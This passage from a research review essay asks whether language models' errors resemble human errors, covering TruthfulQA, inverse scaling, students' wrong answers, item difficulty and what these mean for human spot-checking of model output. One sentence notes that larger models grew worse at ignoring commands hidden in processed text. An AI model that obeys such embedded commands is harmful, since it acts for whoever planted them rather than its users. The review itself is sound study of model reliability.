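| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 58.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 67.0% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 76.2% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 79.4% |

The largest model was the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. But most of the smallest model's true answers were uninformative, like its answer about the mirror. True but uninformative answers nearly disappeared as size increased, while the share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly. Larger models gave definite answers more often, and these were usually false. They also did worse on a multiple-choice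 version, where vagueness helps less, though no model did significantly better than guessing on it.

The filtering seems to explain only part of this trend. It could have produced the trend by itself, since it removed questions that the largest GPT-3 got right but kept ones that only the smaller models got right. But on the 380 unfiltered questions, the average truth score still fell from 0.378 for the smallest GPT-3 to 0.284 for the largest, although the second largest did worst, at 0.258. The share of true answers from GPT-Neo/J, a separate model family not used in the filtering, also fell from 44% to 27% as size increased. Lin and colleagues then changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these questions, so the form of the questions did not cause the decline.

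The study is weaker evidence about how humanlike the errors were. Lin and colleagues relied on their own sense of what people get wrong. Their human comparison was one person who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and got 94% right, which doesn't show how many people believe each falsehood. The scores also measured whether an answer was true, not whether a false answer was the popular one.

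### Inverse scaling and its reversal

Inverse scaling is when larger models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a public contest to find more examples. The contest drew 99 submissions, and 11 won third prizes. None won a higher prize, because no task showed clearly enough that the failures would matter in practice.

McKenzie and colleagues attributed only one of the eleven winning tasks to imitation of undesirable patterns in the training text, which is also how they explain the TruthfulQA trend. That task tests modus tollens, as in the argument "If John has a pet, then he has a dog. John doesn't have a dog. Therefore, John doesn't have a pet." Such arguments are valid, but people often get them wrong. Small models almost always accepted them, while larger ones almost always rejected them. However, the correct answer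 to every question was "yes", so a small model could have scored 100% just by favouring "yes".

The other ten tasks are easy for people, who agreed with at least 98% of the official answers. In one, the model must write a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", and larger models more often preferred "fonder". In another, the prompt redefines π as 462 and the model must give its first digit, and larger models tended to be worse at choosing 4. McKenzie and colleagues think that the larger models had learned the familiar text too strongly for the instruction to override it. These errors come from imitating human writing, but people rarely make them, so better imitation can make a model's mistakes more alien.

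Many of the trends reversed in still larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM, whose largest version used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. On six of the eleven tasks, performance fell with size and then rose again. It kept falling on four and rose throughout on one. They tentatively suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor task", such as answering a question as if the word "not" weren't there. Small models would be unable to do either task and would guess, medium-sized ones would do the easier task, and the largest would do the real one. Similarly, as the GPT models improved, the tempting wrong answers to trick questions became more common and then less common.

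The recovery was often incomplete. The largest PaLM still did worse than the smallest on modus tollens, although all sizes were almost perfect when they saw one worked example and wrote out their reasoning. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on modus tollens but did worse than every GPT-3 model on the altered quotations. On another task, which tests whether a model ignores commands hidden in the text it is processing, models improved up to a certain size and then got worse, apparently because they had become better at following instructions of any kind.

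Training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, also had mixed effects. It made inverse scaling stronger on a task where models must copy a sentence without correcting its typos. But further training helped on TruthfulQA, where Lin and colleagues report that the largest versions of InstructGPT, a GPT-3 model trained on human preferences, began to improve with size again. So did an Anthropic model trained to behave as if it had been told to be helpful, honest and harmless, whereas the same model without this training kept getting worse as it grew.

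### Newer models and flaws in the benchmark

By early 2025, the models that scored highest on TruthfulQA were often the most capable ones. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a post by the benchmark's creators, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is probably close to human level. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, also seemed to improve with size, though they scored well below chat models of similar general ability. The gap suggests that much of the chat models' advantage comes from later training. But the base models' apparent improvement suggests that better imitation doesn't always produce more falsehoods. Larger base models may be better at recognizing when a question calls for a factual answer. The web also contains many corrections of popular myths, and one of the sources for TruthfulQA's true answers is Wikipedia's list of common misconceptions.

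Some of the improvement may come from memorization. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) found that 47% of the TruthfulQA questions it checked were available online, and reports that models tend to score higher on test questions that have leaked this way.

The multiple-choice versions also contain clues to the right answer. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could in theory reach 79.6% on the original version without reading the questions. For instance, if two options mean the same thing, neither can be the only correct one. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false one. Models scored similarly on both versions, so the creators doubt that models had relied much on these clues.

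The new version also contains surface clues to the right answers. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length and the number of negations, and it picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. According to the project's web page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. This is natural in a test about myths, where the truth is often "no", but a model that tends to deny things would look well informed. When Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to these clues, 476 of 790 remained and the classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2%. Fourteen open models kept roughly the same ranking on the reduced set (a rank correlation of 0.915), so the clues probably don't account for most of the differences between them.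 The clues don't affect the 2021 results for full-sentence answers, because those models never saw the options.

TruthfulQA is a poor test of the strongest current models because their scores are near human level, its questions have leaked, and surface clues can give away the answers. On other recent tests, large models are still drawn to wrong answers. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) covers 22 models and four sets of questions, and reports that models chose a popular but incorrect option 66% of the time in one arrangement of the options. This failure differs from believing a myth, since a model may choose a name simply because it appears often in the training text.

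Inverse scaling hasn't disappeared either. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems on which larger models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families do worse than smaller ones. These include mathematics and reading comprehension problems, so popular misconceptions are unlikely to be the general cause. They make up between 3.9% and 11.3% of the problems in each benchmark, and some problems in any large collection would show this pattern by chance.

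### Students' wrong answers

Exam questions that many students have answered come with a count of how many chose each wrong answer, which TruthfulQA lacks. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, collected 3,202 such questions in mathematics, biology, physics, social sciences, humanities and reading. Each question had four options and responses from at least 50 students, more than 5% of whom got it wrong. On average, 60.5% of students answered correctly. The researchers gave the questions to Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

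When a model got a question wrong, they calculated an alignment score:

alignment = (share of students who chose the model's wrong option) / (share who chose the most common wrong option)

Suppose 30% of students chose option B, 20% chose C and 15% chose D, all wrong answers. A model that chooses B scores 1, because B was the students' most common wrong answer. A model that chooses C scores 20/30, or about 0.67, and one that chooses D scores 15/30, or 0.5.

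The average score needs careful interpretation, because even random errors score well above zero. In this example, a model that guessed at random among the wrong options would average 0.72, while a student picked at random from those who got the question wrong would average only 0.78. The share of a model's errors that match the students' most common error is easier to interpret, since guessing at random among three wrong options would give one third.

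| Model | Questions missed | Errors that were the students' most common one | Average alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 1,781 | 51.6% | 0.757 |
| Qwen 3B | 1,078 | 55.9% | 0.784 |
| Qwen 14B | 561 | 58.6% | 0.803 |
| Qwen 72B | 435 | 59.3% | 0.783 |
| Llama 1B | 1,887 | 49.2% | 0.731 |
| Llama 8B | 1,259 | 51.4% | 0.748 |
| Llama 70B | 747 | 54.2% | 0.778 |

Every model made the students' most common error far more often than guessing would produce. The share rose slightly with size in both families. With only 435 errors, the figure for the largest Qwen model has a margin of error of nearly 5 percentage points. The rise from 51.6% to 59.3% is probably real, but the difference between the 14- and 72-billion-parameter models could easily be chance. Size also predicts the share poorly across families, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama matched students slightly less often than the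 3-billion-parameter Qwen.

A higher share may not always be more humanlike. In the example above, the most common wrong answer accounts for only 46% of the students' errors (30 out of 65). Liu and colleagues don't give this figure for the real questions. If it is below 59%, the largest model, when it errs, picks the most common wrong answer more often than students do.

The question format mattered more than model size. For the figures in the table, the researchers showed a model all four options and asked for a letter. When they instead measured how likely each answer's text was after the question, without showing the alternatives, only 39% to 44% of the model errors matched the students' most common wrong answer. Much of the agreement therefore depends on showing the model the options together. Teachers write wrong options to look plausible, and a model may be able to pick the most plausible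 one without having learned the misconception behind it.

Liu and colleagues also compared the probabilities that models gave to the wrong options with the shares of students who chose them. For the five models with 7 billion parameters or more, the correlations were between 0.28 and 0.37 with letters, and between 0.13 and 0.18 with answer texts. These are fairly weak, since even 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in what students chose.

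### Why larger models match students slightly more often

One explanation for the rise is that larger models have absorbed students' misconceptions more fully, as the idea of imitative falsehoods would predict. But each model's percentage covers only the questions it got wrong, so the table does not compare the models on the same questions. The largest Qwen model missed about a quarter as many as the smallest. The questions a strong model still gets wrong may be those with one very tempting wrong option, which students also choose.

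A made-up example shows that this selection effect could be large enough. Suppose 1,000 questions each have a very tempting wrong option, which accounts for 70% of errors by both models and students. Another 2,000 have more evenly matched wrong options, and the most common one accounts for 40% of errors. If a small model misses half of each group, 50% of its errors match the students' most common wrong answer. If a large model misses 30% of the first group and 7.5% of the second, 60% of its errors do. The share rises by ten points, more than in the real data, even though both models choose among the wrong options in the same way.

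The same selection problem can arise whenever researchers report humanlike errors as a share of each model's own errors. Richardson and colleagues reported logical fallacies this way, but selection is a less obvious explanation for their result because stronger models did not get more of those problems right.

Guessing by small models could also produce the rise, as weak models' garbled answers could in the fallacy study. Small models often have trouble with the multiple-choice format, and some tend to pick a particular letter regardless of the answer it labels. If 30% of the smallest Qwen model's errors were blind guesses and the rest followed the same pattern as the largest model's errors, its share would be almost exactly the observed 51.6%.

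### Comparing models on the same questions

Comparing a small and a large model only on questions that both miss would show whether the large one chooses the students' most common wrong answer more often, and selection could not explain the difference because the questions would be the same. Liu and colleagues do not report this comparison. Their data would leave at most 435 questions for the largest Qwen model, probably enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points but not one of two or three.

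Their correlations come closer to ruling out selection, because they use each model's probabilities for the wrong options on every question, including those it got right. With answer letters, the correlation for Qwen rose more clearly among the smaller models, then went from 0.341 at 7 billion parameters to 0.365 at 14 billion and 0.352 at 72 billion. For Llama it rose from 0.283 at 8 billion to 0.296 at 70 billion. With answer texts, where a preference for certain letters can't interfere, it rose from 0.131 to 0.183 for Qwen and from 0.149 to 0.176 for Llama over the same sizes. A little of the growing resemblance seems to remain when selection is ruled out, but the increase is too small to suggest that larger models share many more of the students' misconceptions.

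*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) also compared models on the same questions. It tested 18 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 1,053 questions from American school tests and Cambridge English exams. Large models put nearly all their probability on one option, so the researchers first adjusted each model's confidence to fit the human responses as well as possible. After this adjustment, larger models' probabilities were closer to the shares of people who chose each option.

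The researchers then compared the models with a simple formula that gives the same probability to the right answer on every question and divides the rest equally among the wrong options. Only a few very large models did significantly better than this formula, and only on one group of English questions. Even the largest models therefore did not predict well how people's errors divide among the wrong options. This counts against the idea that larger models have learned many more misconceptions, but not decisively, because the measure also penalizes misplaced confidence. A model could rank the wrong options in roughly the right order and still do worse than the formula.

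Language models have mostly done poorly at predicting students' mistakes, though one might expect larger models to do this well if they had taken up students' misconceptions. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), models simulated students, and their most common wrong answer matched that of real students on only about 31% to 47% of the questions. Models that were weaker at mathematics mostly simulated students better. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also have difficulty reproducing students' incorrect answers. In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), models had moderate success at picking the most common wrong answer, but most were no better than chance at picking the least common one. These results are only indirect evidence, because predicting a mistake is a different skill from making it, but they suggest that larger models lack detailed information about which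 errors students find tempting.

Researchers have applied the best method for separating the explanations only to models. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed the responses of 189 models to 31,554 multiple-choice questions. They adapted a statistical method from educational testing that estimates how the appeal of each option changes with ability. In its basic form, the probability that a model of ability θ chooses option k is proportional to exp(aₖθ + cₖ), where cₖ is the option's general appeal and aₖ describes whether it gains or loses appeal as ability rises. Fei and colleagues added terms for guessing and for preferring certain letters, so the method also accounts for small models that answer badly for those reasons.

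In one study, weak and strong models tended to choose different wrong options. For example, in an astronomy question whose right answer is the Sun, models with partial knowledge tended to choose "Saturn". The pattern is so regular that models' wrong choices alone, without their number of correct answers, nearly reproduce the ranking of models by ability (a rank correlation of 0.943). Selection therefore can't be the full explanation in general, because models of different ability choose differently among the wrong options of the same question. But the study has no human responses, so it doesn't show whether stronger models move towards the options that people choose or away from them.

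Researchers could find out by fitting the same curves to questions with known student responses, like Liu and colleagues'. If larger models absorb students' misconceptions, the students' most common wrong answer should gain appeal relative to the other wrong options as model ability rises. If the rise in the table comes only from selection, that answer's relative appeal should stay the same. Nobody seems to have published this analysis yet.

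## What is hard for people and what is hard for models

People who check others' work usually look hardest at the parts they would find difficult themselves. An accountant may read the tax treatment of a merger twice and skim the column totals. This works with human colleagues because someone who understands mergers can almost always add. Whether it works with language models depends on whether models and people have similar item difficulty, which is how often a group gets an item wrong. If models mostly miss the questions people find hard, supervisors will look for errors in the right places, even when a model's wrong answer isn't the one people tend to choose.

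Most studies find that models do somewhat worse on questions that are harder for people. But the relation is weak enough that someone who checked only the questions people find hard would miss many errors, and it is not clearly stronger in larger models.

### Easy questions and models up to 2023

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared people's expectations with the errors of 32 models from 2020 to 2023. Ten were GPT models from OpenAI, ranging from a 350-million-parameter GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ten were LLaMA models from Meta, and twelve came from BLOOM, an open scientific collaboration. Seventeen were base models, and developers had trained the other fifteen further to follow instructions or give answers that people prefer.

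The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambled anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another city, and answered science questions from school to graduate level. They also did practical tasks such as shortening the talks in a conference schedule. The researchers worded each question in 15 different ways and used a program to sort about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. An avoidant answer could be a refusal, an evasion, or text that did not answer the question.

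To measure human difficulty, they asked people how likely the average person was to fail, and used the replies to convert a simple property of each question into a score from 0 to 100. The property was the number of carries for addition and the number of letters for anagrams. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored 35, and a 16-letter anagram scored 97. The scores describe how hard people expect a question to be, which suits a study of supervision. Most participants were not experts, so scores on some tasks are very high.

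Models in all three families got fewer questions right as the questions got harder for people, with BLOOM on addition as the only clear exception. But they also got easy questions wrong. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct even on the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. Science was the only subject where GPT-4 had a range, from easy to medium, in which it was almost always right. Zhou and colleagues describe models that could add 50-digit numbers but failed when asked to "Add 3913 and 92", and then got it right when the question was "3913 + 92 =".

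Newer models also responded differently when they didn't answer correctly. Early GPT models often gave avoidant answers, while GPT-4 almost never did, and incorrect answers replaced much of that avoidance. Among base models, the shares of correct and incorrect answers both rose with training compute. Avoidance also didn't reliably increase on harder questions, though that is what one would want from a model that recognized its limits.

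Much of the early models' avoidance was unusable text rather than caution, so "fewer refusals" is a slightly misleading summary of this change. The smallest GPT-3 scored well for truthfulness on TruthfulQA for a similar reason. Still, the change made supervision harder, even if the early models were no better at recognizing what they didn't know, because users can see that something has gone wrong when an answer is unusable but get no such warning when it is plausible and incorrect.

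In another survey, people judged whether the models' answers were correct. Zhou and colleagues looked for a range of difficulty in which models rarely erred and people caught the few errors. They found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, which are both simple to check. According to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*, participants typically accepted 10 to 40% of the wrong answers as correct. Participants could tell which questions were hard, but they did not reject answers to those questions more often. Specialists would presumably catch more errors in their own field, though many people use models for questions outside their field.

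### What later models changed

None of these models was a reasoning model or could use tools such as a calculator. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues also collected dozens of similar failures in models from 2024, including OpenAI's o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They picked these examples by hand, so the examples show that such errors still happened, but not how often.

Exam results give a better idea of how often models fail questions that people find easy. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, questions from the US medical licensing examination, Cambridge English reading tests, and the reading and maths parts of the SAT, the American college admission test. Among the third of the questions that people found easiest, the share that most of the models got wrong ranged from 0 to 1.3%, depending on the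 test. Questions that are easy for students but hard for models in general have therefore become rare in exams. A single model can still miss an easy question that most others get right, and the study does not report how often that happened.

Models have also improved at simple arithmetic. In a test designed for children, described below, GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every maths question in the analysis right.

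Models are still less reliable on easy requests outside exams. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that requires a model to handle small variations of the same request. On word-count instructions, GPT-5 scored 96% on ordinary accuracy and 88% on the stricter score, while Qwen3-32B dropped from 83% to 40%. GPT-5 was much more dependable, but a user who had seen it follow such an instruction once would still overestimate its reliability.

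It is less clear whether models have become better at declining to answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about concepts that don't exist, which a model should point out. Larger Qwen 3 models generally did so more often, up to 14 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter version, however, made up answers substantially more often, as did the largest Llama 3 model, and in some cases they did worse than the smallest models in their families. Results from two families can't establish a general trend, but they show that larger models don't always do better on such questions.

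### Predicted and experienced difficulty

Li and colleagues mainly asked whether the same exam questions are hard for models and students. They compared the students' results with predicted difficulty, which is a model's estimate of how hard a question is for students, and with experienced difficulty, which they worked out from the models' own mistakes. A model could match the students' results well on one measure and badly on the other.

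To predict difficulty, each model saw a question with its correct answer and estimated how hard it was for students. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between these estimates and the students' results. GPT-4.1 did best, averaging 0.44 over the four tests, while GPT-5 reached only 0.34. The average for all 21 models was 0.28. The difficulty estimates were also too close together and too low, which means the models overrated the students.

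In every pair of smaller and larger models from the same generation in the study, the larger one predicted better. The correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.10 for Llama 2, from 0.24 to 0.35 for Qwen2.5, from 0.26 to 0.31 for Qwen3, from 0.31 to 0.40 for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, and from 0.40 to 0.44 for the two versions of GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that scale does not reliably help, which is true of the step from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. GPT-5 was the best model on the medical questions (0.36) but one of the worst on SAT maths (0.25).

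Some of GPT-5's weakness also seems to have been noise. The researchers asked each model for four estimates, one with no role and three while imagining it was a weak, average or strong student. Averaging the four raised GPT-5 from 0.34 to 0.47 and GPT-4.1 from 0.44 to 0.51, which more than halved the gap. Playing a weak student usually changed the models' accuracy on the questions themselves by less than one percentage point.

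To estimate experienced difficulty, Li and colleagues treated the 21 models as a class of students and fitted a Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

P(model answers correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of being right. Because every model answered every question, ranking the questions by β amounts to ranking them by how many models got them wrong.

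| Test | Questions | Match with students: predicted difficulty (average model) | Match with students: experienced difficulty | Questions that over 90% of models solved | The same, among the hardest third for students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
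| SAT maths | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

According to Li and colleagues, experienced difficulty matches students even less well than predicted difficulty does. This is true only in comparison with the better predictors, such as GPT-4.1 (0.44) and GPT-5 (0.34). The figures for experienced difficulty average 0.28, which is no different from the average model's predictions.

The low correlations may also exaggerate how much the difficulty of the questions differs between models and students. On three quarters of the medical questions, at least 19 of the 21 models answered correctly, so these questions can have only three different ranks (19, 20 or 21 models correct). The models' results hardly distinguish between these questions, so their correlation with anything else will be low. The weakest models also add noise. Llama 2 7B got 23% on SAT maths, about the same as guessing among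 four options.

The last two columns avoid some of this problem. On the reading and maths tests, models had more trouble with the questions that students found hardest. For SAT maths, over 90% of models solved 54.6% of all questions but only 32.2% of the hardest third. On the medical test the two figures were closer, at 75.6% and 70.4%. This may be because many questions are hard for medical students when they involve rare facts, and models have read far more medicine than any student. Questions that require difficult reasoning seem more likely to be hard for both students and models.

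The models' predictions of what students would find hard resembled each other more than they resembled the students' results, most clearly among the stronger models. Li and colleagues call this a "machine consensus". It isn't evidence that the models make the same mistakes themselves. The researchers did compute experienced difficulty, but for all the models together rather than individually, so that measure can't show whether larger models find more of the same things hard as people do.

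### Children's tests and word puzzles

In *LEVANTE-bench*, Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison with vision–language models, which process pictures as well as text. They used data from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The children had done six multiple-choice tasks: maths, vocabulary, sentence understanding, pattern puzzles, imagining rotated shapes, and judging what characters in a story believe or feel. Nineteen open models, with 256 million to 38 billion parameters, and three commercial models answered each item at least ten times.

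Larger models matched children more closely in which tasks were hard, but even the commercial models matched the children less closely than two random halves of the children matched each other. Within each task, the correlations between item difficulty for children and for models were mostly positive but small, and slightly higher for larger models. Guessing by the small models may explain some of that increase, because guesses are unrelated to difficulty and would keep those models' correlations near zero.

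Children and models also differed systematically. Compared with the models, children were relatively good at addition and relatively bad at fractions. Flat shapes were easier than solid ones for children to rotate, but harder for models. All the models scored close to chance on rotation overall, even commercial ones that had no trouble with the maths, which would be an unexpected combination in a child.

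Tan and colleagues also compared which answers children and models chose. On maths, sentence understanding and the story questions, the smallest models' choices were most like those of less able children, who were often younger, while the larger models' choices were most like those of more able children. A larger model may therefore become more like one group of people and less like another, so whether its errors count as more humanlike depends on the group used for comparison. On vocabulary and the pattern puzzles, the match depended more on the particular model than on its size.

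In word puzzles, by contrast, scale barely changed how closely models' errors matched human difficulty. Players of the *New York Times* Spelling Bee make as many words as they can from seven letters, and every word must include one given letter. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, used 58 puzzles with data on how many of 10,000 players had found each word. They tested four standard Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The largest did much better than the smallest, with a combined score for accuracy and completeness of 0.343 against 0.187. But the rank correlation between the words the models missed and the words people found hard stayed between 0.28 and 0.30 at every size.

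The correlation was 0.36 for a Qwen3 of another design, 0.41 for GPT-5-mini and 0.42 for Claude Haiku 4.5. It was lower for the standard Qwen3 models, probably in part because they found so few words. If each word counts as either found or missed, the highest possible correlation is about 0.73 for the largest Qwen3, which found 23% of the words, and about 0.81 for GPT-5-mini, which found 68%. The difference between these maximums is too small to explain the whole gap. Something other than size in how companies build their models may make the models' difficulties more like people's, but the study could not identify it.

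When "data" was a possible answer, 91% of players found it, but the models found it in only 6% of attempts. The figures for "papa", "momma" and "illicit" were similar. Tuck and Verma suggest that models pass over words with unusual or repeated letter patterns. However, 30 of their 39 combinations of model and settings used Qwen3, and these missed most words of any kind. Still, even if every success with "data" came from GPT-5-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5, those two would have found it in only about 27% of their attempts. The game offers hints, which may have raised the players' figures somewhat.

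A task can also be easy for people but hard for models. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 published results on how well models mark schoolchildren's short written answers. How hard people found a question to mark had no detectable effect on how well models marked it, and some of the questions people found easiest to mark were among the hardest for models. With only ten questions, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate relation. But the result is a reason not to have models mark a question just because people find it easy.

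These studies differ on the effect of scale. Larger models tracked human difficulty slightly better in the children's tests but no better in the Spelling Bee. The children's tests cover more tasks and models, while the Spelling Bee has much better data on each item. Neither shows a strong relation between human and model difficulty at any model size.

### Difficulty in reading

People slow down or look back when a sentence is hard to read, even if they end up understanding it. Researchers compare this behaviour with a number they can calculate from a language model, the surprisal of each word:

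surprisal = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

Boeve and Bogaerts (2025), in *A systematic evaluation of Dutch large language models' surprisal estimates*, explain that readers have more difficulty with less predictable words, and that the most influential theory of this effect relates the difficulty to the logarithm of a word's probability. Surprisal is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability, so a word to which the model gives a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits.

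By 2023, researchers had found that surprisal from larger language models fitted human reading times less well than surprisal from smaller ones, even though larger models predict text better. One likely reason is that a large model is trained on so much text that it can predict rare names and phrases that still surprise an ordinary reader. The title of *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) suggests the same pattern. An n-gram model predicts each word from only the few words before it, so it predicts text much less well than any modern language model.

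Garden-path sentences, which initially mislead the reader, show a larger gap. In "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion", the hiker seems to have discovered a dog until the word "was" forces the reader to start again. *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* (Timkey et al., 2026) recorded the eye movements of 368 people reading difficult sentences like this one and compared them with 409 types of surprisal estimate from many language models. Surprisal predicted fairly well how long people paused while they kept reading forward, but not how much they reread.

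The National Science Foundation's *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities* reports that in the ambiguous sentences, people were about 92% more likely to look back from the word that revealed the misunderstanding, while the largest increase any model predicted was 8%. People also spent an extra 584 milliseconds rereading after the confusing part, but the highest prediction was 29 milliseconds. The study used many kinds of estimate, so these gaps are unlikely to be simply the result of choosing an unsuitable model.

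Fine-tuning can make a language model's surprisal better account for the extra reading time on garden-path sentences, as *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) shows. Because the models were trained specifically for this purpose, the result doesn't show how ordinary models behave.

Surprisal measures how well a model predicts a word, so these results don't show whether models misunderstand garden-path sentences. The difference between what people and models find difficult matters when developers use a model in place of a human reader. The National Science Foundation gives the example of an AI assistant that explains how to put up a shelf. If its developers test the instructions on another model, that model may have no trouble with a step that leaves people unsure whether to drill before or after finding the wall stud.

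### How people generalize from one answer to the next

Supervisors can't test a model on everything, so they judge it partly by answers they have already seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people do this. They asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them the model's answer to another question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements, with questions from 79 tasks in two large sets of tests for language models.

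For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. The researchers therefore focused on pairs that seemed likely to matter, and trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict when people would revise an estimate. It did so fairly well, so people's generalizations follow regular patterns. Wrong answers affected people's beliefs more than right ones. On average, BERT predicted a 46% chance of revision after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

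MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) reports that participants were quite good at predicting whether someone who had answered one question correctly would get a related one right, but much worse at predicting this for a language model. In one of Vafa and colleagues' examples, Llama-2 70B kept track of three football players as they swapped positions, and people then expected it to solve an almost identical problem, but it didn't. In another, it calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic.

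A better model can therefore be worse in use. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. People soon learn to give model A only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. They see model B solve an advanced problem and give it all three kinds of problem. If these are equally common, model B gets a third of them wrong, although it can do everything model A can. Vafa and colleagues proved that for any two models, as long as neither is always right or always wrong, some way of choosing questions makes the weaker one perform better.

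To find out whether it happens with real models, they scored how well people's beliefs would fit the answers of eight models. If b is the probability that a person gives to the model being right, and y is 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score for a question is:

score = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

α sets how much a mistake matters. With α = 1, trust in a right answer counts as much as distrust of a wrong one, which suits someone who uses the model whenever it is more likely right than wrong. With α = 99, the score suits someone who uses the model only when they are 99% sure it is right. The researchers divided the total by the highest possible total, so a perfect fit scores 1.

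With α = 1, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, and Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored lowest, at 0.466. With α = 99, the order reversed, and GPT-4 came last with 0.379, against 0.392 for Alpaca. These results are the basis for the claim that stronger models can do worse where mistakes have serious consequences.

The reversal appears in these figures, but it is very small, and the scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions without margins of error. With α = 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions that a model gets wrong. A score of 0.379 means that people would give GPT-4 slightly more than a 60% chance of being right on questions it missed, and the figure for Alpaca is nearly the same. Dividing by the highest possible total also removes GPT-4's main advantage, which is that it makes fewer mistakes. If GPT-4 missed 20 questions in 100 and Alpaca missed 60, people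 would wrongly expect a correct answer about 13 times with GPT-4 and 37 times with Alpaca.

The reversal also doesn't show that GPT-4 fails on stranger questions. Vafa and colleagues used BERT's predictions in place of fresh human judgements, and BERT's only information about a model was whether that model had answered the earlier question correctly. A model that is right more often will raise people's confidence more often, including on questions it goes on to miss. This alone could produce a difference of 0.013. The study does establish that people's expectations were poor for every model, and that better accuracy had not made the remaining failures easier to foresee. Vafa and colleagues note that people may improve with experience.

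### Spot checks, escalation and trust

Many organizations can't check every answer a model gives, so they might have a person review only the questions that people find hard. Li and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how well this would work. Suppose a reviewer checks the third of the exam questions that students find hardest. Of the questions that at least three of the 21 models got wrong, the reviewer would see about 40% of those from the medical and Cambridge exams, about 46% of those from SAT reading and 50% of those from SAT maths. Checking a random third would catch 33%. Human difficulty is therefore a useful guide, but the reviewer would still not see at least half of the questions these models got wrong. These figures are for a mixed group of models, and a single strong model's errors could be spread differently.

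Li and colleagues found only weak signs that models can flag their own likely errors. They paired questions a model had missed with questions it had answered correctly, and checked which one in each pair the model had rated as harder. The missed question got the higher rating about 56% of the time for the average model and 67% for GPT-5, compared with 50% for guessing. The test is somewhat unfair because the models were estimating difficulty for students, not their own chance of success, so asking them directly about their confidence might work better. Still, sending a case to a person only when the model calls it hard would miss many errors.

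Random checks of easy cases can fill part of this gap, because they don't depend on anyone's guess about where a model will fail. If a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen easy answers and finds no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1%. But this assumes that the reviewer recognizes mistakes, and in Zhou and colleagues' survey people typically accepted 10 to 40% of the wrong answers. If reviewers accept 25% of wrong answers, a model that errs on 8% of cases will appear to err on 6%. An organization can estimate how many mistakes its reviewers miss by including answers it knows are wrong.

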